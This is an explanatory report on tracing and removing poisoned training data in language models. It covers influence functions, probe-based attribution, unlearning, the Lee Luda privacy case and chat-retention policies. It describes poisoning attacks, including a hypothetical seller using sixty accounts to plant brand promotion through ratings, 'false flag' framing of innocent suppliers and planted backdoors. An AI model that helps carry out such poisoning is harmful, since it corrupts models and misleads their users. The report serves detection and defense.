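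Shan and colleagues warn about "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs a wrong answer so that the method traces it to an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. They also point out that the company can use the records to identify a culprit only if it has reliable information about who supplied them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to federated learning, where the aim is to find the dishonest contributors themselves.

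### Does this work for language models?

Researchers who trace a language model's behaviour often use influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if the company retrained the model without a particular record:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(record)

Here g is the direction in which training on a piece of text pushes the model's parameters, and H⁻¹ corrects for the model being more sensitive in some directions than in others. A high score suggests that the record made the answer more likely. H is enormous for a large model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Shan and colleagues tried an influence function on the yellow-square attack and got precision and recall below 69%.

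The most encouraging result for preference data uses a different method. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. Before preference tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, though nobody had planted this fault. Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between its new, compliant answers and its earlier refusals. They then searched 378,000 training pairs for those with a similar difference between the approved and rejected answers. The closest matches were harmful requests where the approved answer was the one that complied.

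Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful responses by 63%. Reversing the labels on those pairs cut harmful responses by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at maths. Twenty language models had written the answers in this dataset, and the largest reduction, 84%, came when Xiao and Aranguri removed everything from the worst four. This much cruder method is close to excluding data from banned accounts, as a company might. It worked better than picking out individual records, though the four models may have supplied more than 30,000 of the pairs.

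Rosser and Lee got much worse results with a later OLMo model in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They looked at seven behaviours, including refusing requests, using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% of training records that seemed most responsible, and then tried 25%. Except for refusals, this rarely worked better than removing records at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the records contained "valid" alongside words like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% didn't reduce how often the model told users that their feelings are valid.

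They suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any assistant training brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. The fault in Goodfire's experiment also concerned refusals, so the two results don't really conflict.

Rosser and Lee's methods did better when the researchers knew which records had caused the problem. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless chats, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. They then used each method to select 6,000 records to remove.

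| How they chose the records | Bad records removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each record | 5,837 | 0% |

The influence function barely beat chance, while a language model that read the records removed the problem completely. The language model had an advantage because bad financial advice is easy to recognize. The seller's records are ordinary answers about insomnia, so a reader who hadn't been told about the brand would probably approve them.

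Another difficulty is that a company may have to remove nearly all the bad examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this only to about 40%. Training on 5% of the examples, about 300, was enough to produce roughly the full effect. The influence rankings also worked best on the model that produced them, so a company can't expect a ranking computed on a cheaper model to work as well.

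*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions by training small models with and without the examples that taught a particular fact or point of grammar. Records with high scores were relevant on average, but often didn't contain that fact or grammar. The paper also cites earlier work in which a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that state a fact. Searching for the brand name first is therefore sensible, and a high influence score alone would be a poor reason to ban anyone.

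Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its own answers scored, makes tracing harder still. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used it to plant a behaviour in a small model, then tried to find the training answers responsible. Ranking training steps by how much they changed the model, without considering the behaviour, matched or beat the best targeted method in two runs out of three. A user's rating is one step further removed, because it is first used to train a reward model, which then scores the answers.

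Software exists to run these methods at commercial scale. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a library that has run several of them on models with 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. This shows that the calculation is feasible, but not that it finds the right records. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the data that most influenced an answer a "fundamental open problem".

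Companies have traced some faults in commercial models through ordinary investigation. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Its output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to look for a particular kind of mistake in the data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. As with the goblins, the company had made the mistake itself. There seems to be no published case of a company tracing a fault in a commercial chatbot to particular users.

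### Why a good record can belong to bad data

The taxpayers who mark down unwelcome answers would have perfect provenance records, because their accounts are genuine, they agreed to training, and their chats passed every filter. If the company traced a model's bad tax advice to its source, it would find thousands of unconnected people who did nothing wrong. It would have nobody to ban, but the tracing would still be useful because the company would learn to stop using ratings on that subject.

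Signed credentials don't solve this either. Some cameras and editing programs attach a cryptographically signed history to a picture, recording which device took it and how it was changed afterwards. This helps people tell whether a news photograph came from a camera or an image generator. Typed text has no such moment of capture, so a signature could prove only which account sent it. The chatbot company already knows that from its logs, and the user could have copied the text from anywhere.

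### Deleting a record doesn't undo the lesson

Deleting a record after a model has been trained on it doesn't change the model. Suppose ten ratings average 6, and one of them is a false 10. Deleting the list leaves the average at 6. To correct it, someone has to know that the false rating was a 10, subtract it from the total of 60 and divide by nine, which gives about 5.6. A language model is much harder to correct because each record affects how later records change the model, so its effect can't simply be subtracted.

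The reliable remedy is to retrain without the bad records. If they entered only during preference tuning, the company can go back to the model as it was before that stage, which takes far less computation than starting again. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to reduce the retraining needed. The company divides its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so that it has to retrain only the models trained on bad data. This works better for one person's deletion request than for an attack. If an attacker used sixty accounts and these were spread at random over the 20 parts, the company would have to retrain about 19 of the models, even if it kept each account's records together.

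Other methods try to make a finished model forget some of its training data, as Shan and colleagues do in their third step. They needed only a rough copy for comparing groups of records and don't claim it is fit for release. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), and none reliably removed the effects of poisoning, even with a generous computing budget. Further training on correct answers can weaken a bad behaviour, as Souly and colleagues found with their German backdoor, but it doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is gone.

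### Lee Luda and the dating app

The South Korean company Scatter Lab got into trouble because it couldn't show valid consent for its training data. Its chatbot Lee Luda, also spelled Iruda, had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users within a month. In January 2021 users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. It also gave out real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*.

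The messages came from other Scatter Lab apps, including Science of Love, which gave dating advice to people who submitted their private chats from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Luda picked its replies. Deleting a message from that database would stop Luda repeating it, but wouldn't remove what the model had learned from the 9.4 billion training messages.

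Scatter Lab relied on its terms for permission. The terms listed "New Service Development" as a purpose. Civic groups objected to a login page that The Asia Business Daily said replaced consent with the line "By logging in, you agree to the privacy policy". Each chat also had a second participant, who may never have used the app.

The Personal Information Protection Commission decided in April 2021 that agreeing to the clause wasn't explicit consent, because users couldn't have guessed from it that their messages would go into a chatbot. It found eight violations and fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents per user. The fine was small for so much data, though the investigation and publicity must have cost the company more.

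The people who wrote the messages hadn't broken any rule, and no rule on users would have helped. A consent field recording the purpose they had agreed to ("dating advice") could have kept the messages from being selected for training. The ruling also matters to companies that want to trace poisoning. If "new service development" was too vague to cover training a chatbot, a general reference to improving services may not justify keeping people's chats for years in case they are needed for an investigation.

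### Keeping evidence and deleting chats

Privacy law often requires companies to delete personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as legal claims, and forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. An investigator, though, would prefer to keep all the data until the company retires the last model trained on it.

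Anthropic's limits depend on the kind of data, according to its help page *How long do you store my data?*

| Data from Claude's consumer plans | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats the user has deleted | Up to 30 days |
| Chats the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Ratings and the data that goes with them | 5 years |
| Chats flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
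| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

When Anthropic introduced the five-year retention period in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it said longer storage would support model development and safety. Anthropic won't use a deleted chat for future training, but the chat stays in models already trained and training runs under way.

OpenAI's published policy in 2025 was also to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, except where it had to keep them for security or legal reasons or had already separated them from the user's account. A court overrode this policy from May to September 2025, when an order in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

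A 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats can help an attacker. If the seller deletes his chats in April and the model comes out in July, the ordinary copies will be gone before anyone notices the remedy. Anthropic might still have the copies stored with his ratings, but its rules don't specify whether deleting a chat deletes those too. A prohibition can help here, because Anthropic can keep a chat for two years, even if the user deletes it, when its systems flag the chat as a breach of the usage policy. To keep chats with false ratings this way, Anthropic would need a rule that clearly covers such ratings and a system that can recognise them.

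De-identifying training data can also prevent tracing. If the training copy has no link to accounts, engineers may find 6,000 suspicious ratings without learning that they came from sixty accounts. A reasonable compromise is to replace each account name with a random code and have a separate team hold the key, for use only in documented investigations. The engineers could then group records by account without knowing whose they were. European law still treats coded data as personal while the company can reconnect it to a user, so the duty to delete it still applies.

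When a user deletes a chat, the company could erase the text but keep a short record of the account code, date, subject, rating and the training runs that used the chat. These records would still show that each of the seller's accounts approved 100 answers about insomnia, but not what the answers said. The company could then exclude the accounts and identify the affected models, but it probably couldn't prove to a court that the ratings promoted his brand. It would have to tell users plainly that it keeps these records, and delete them once it had retired every model trained on those chats.
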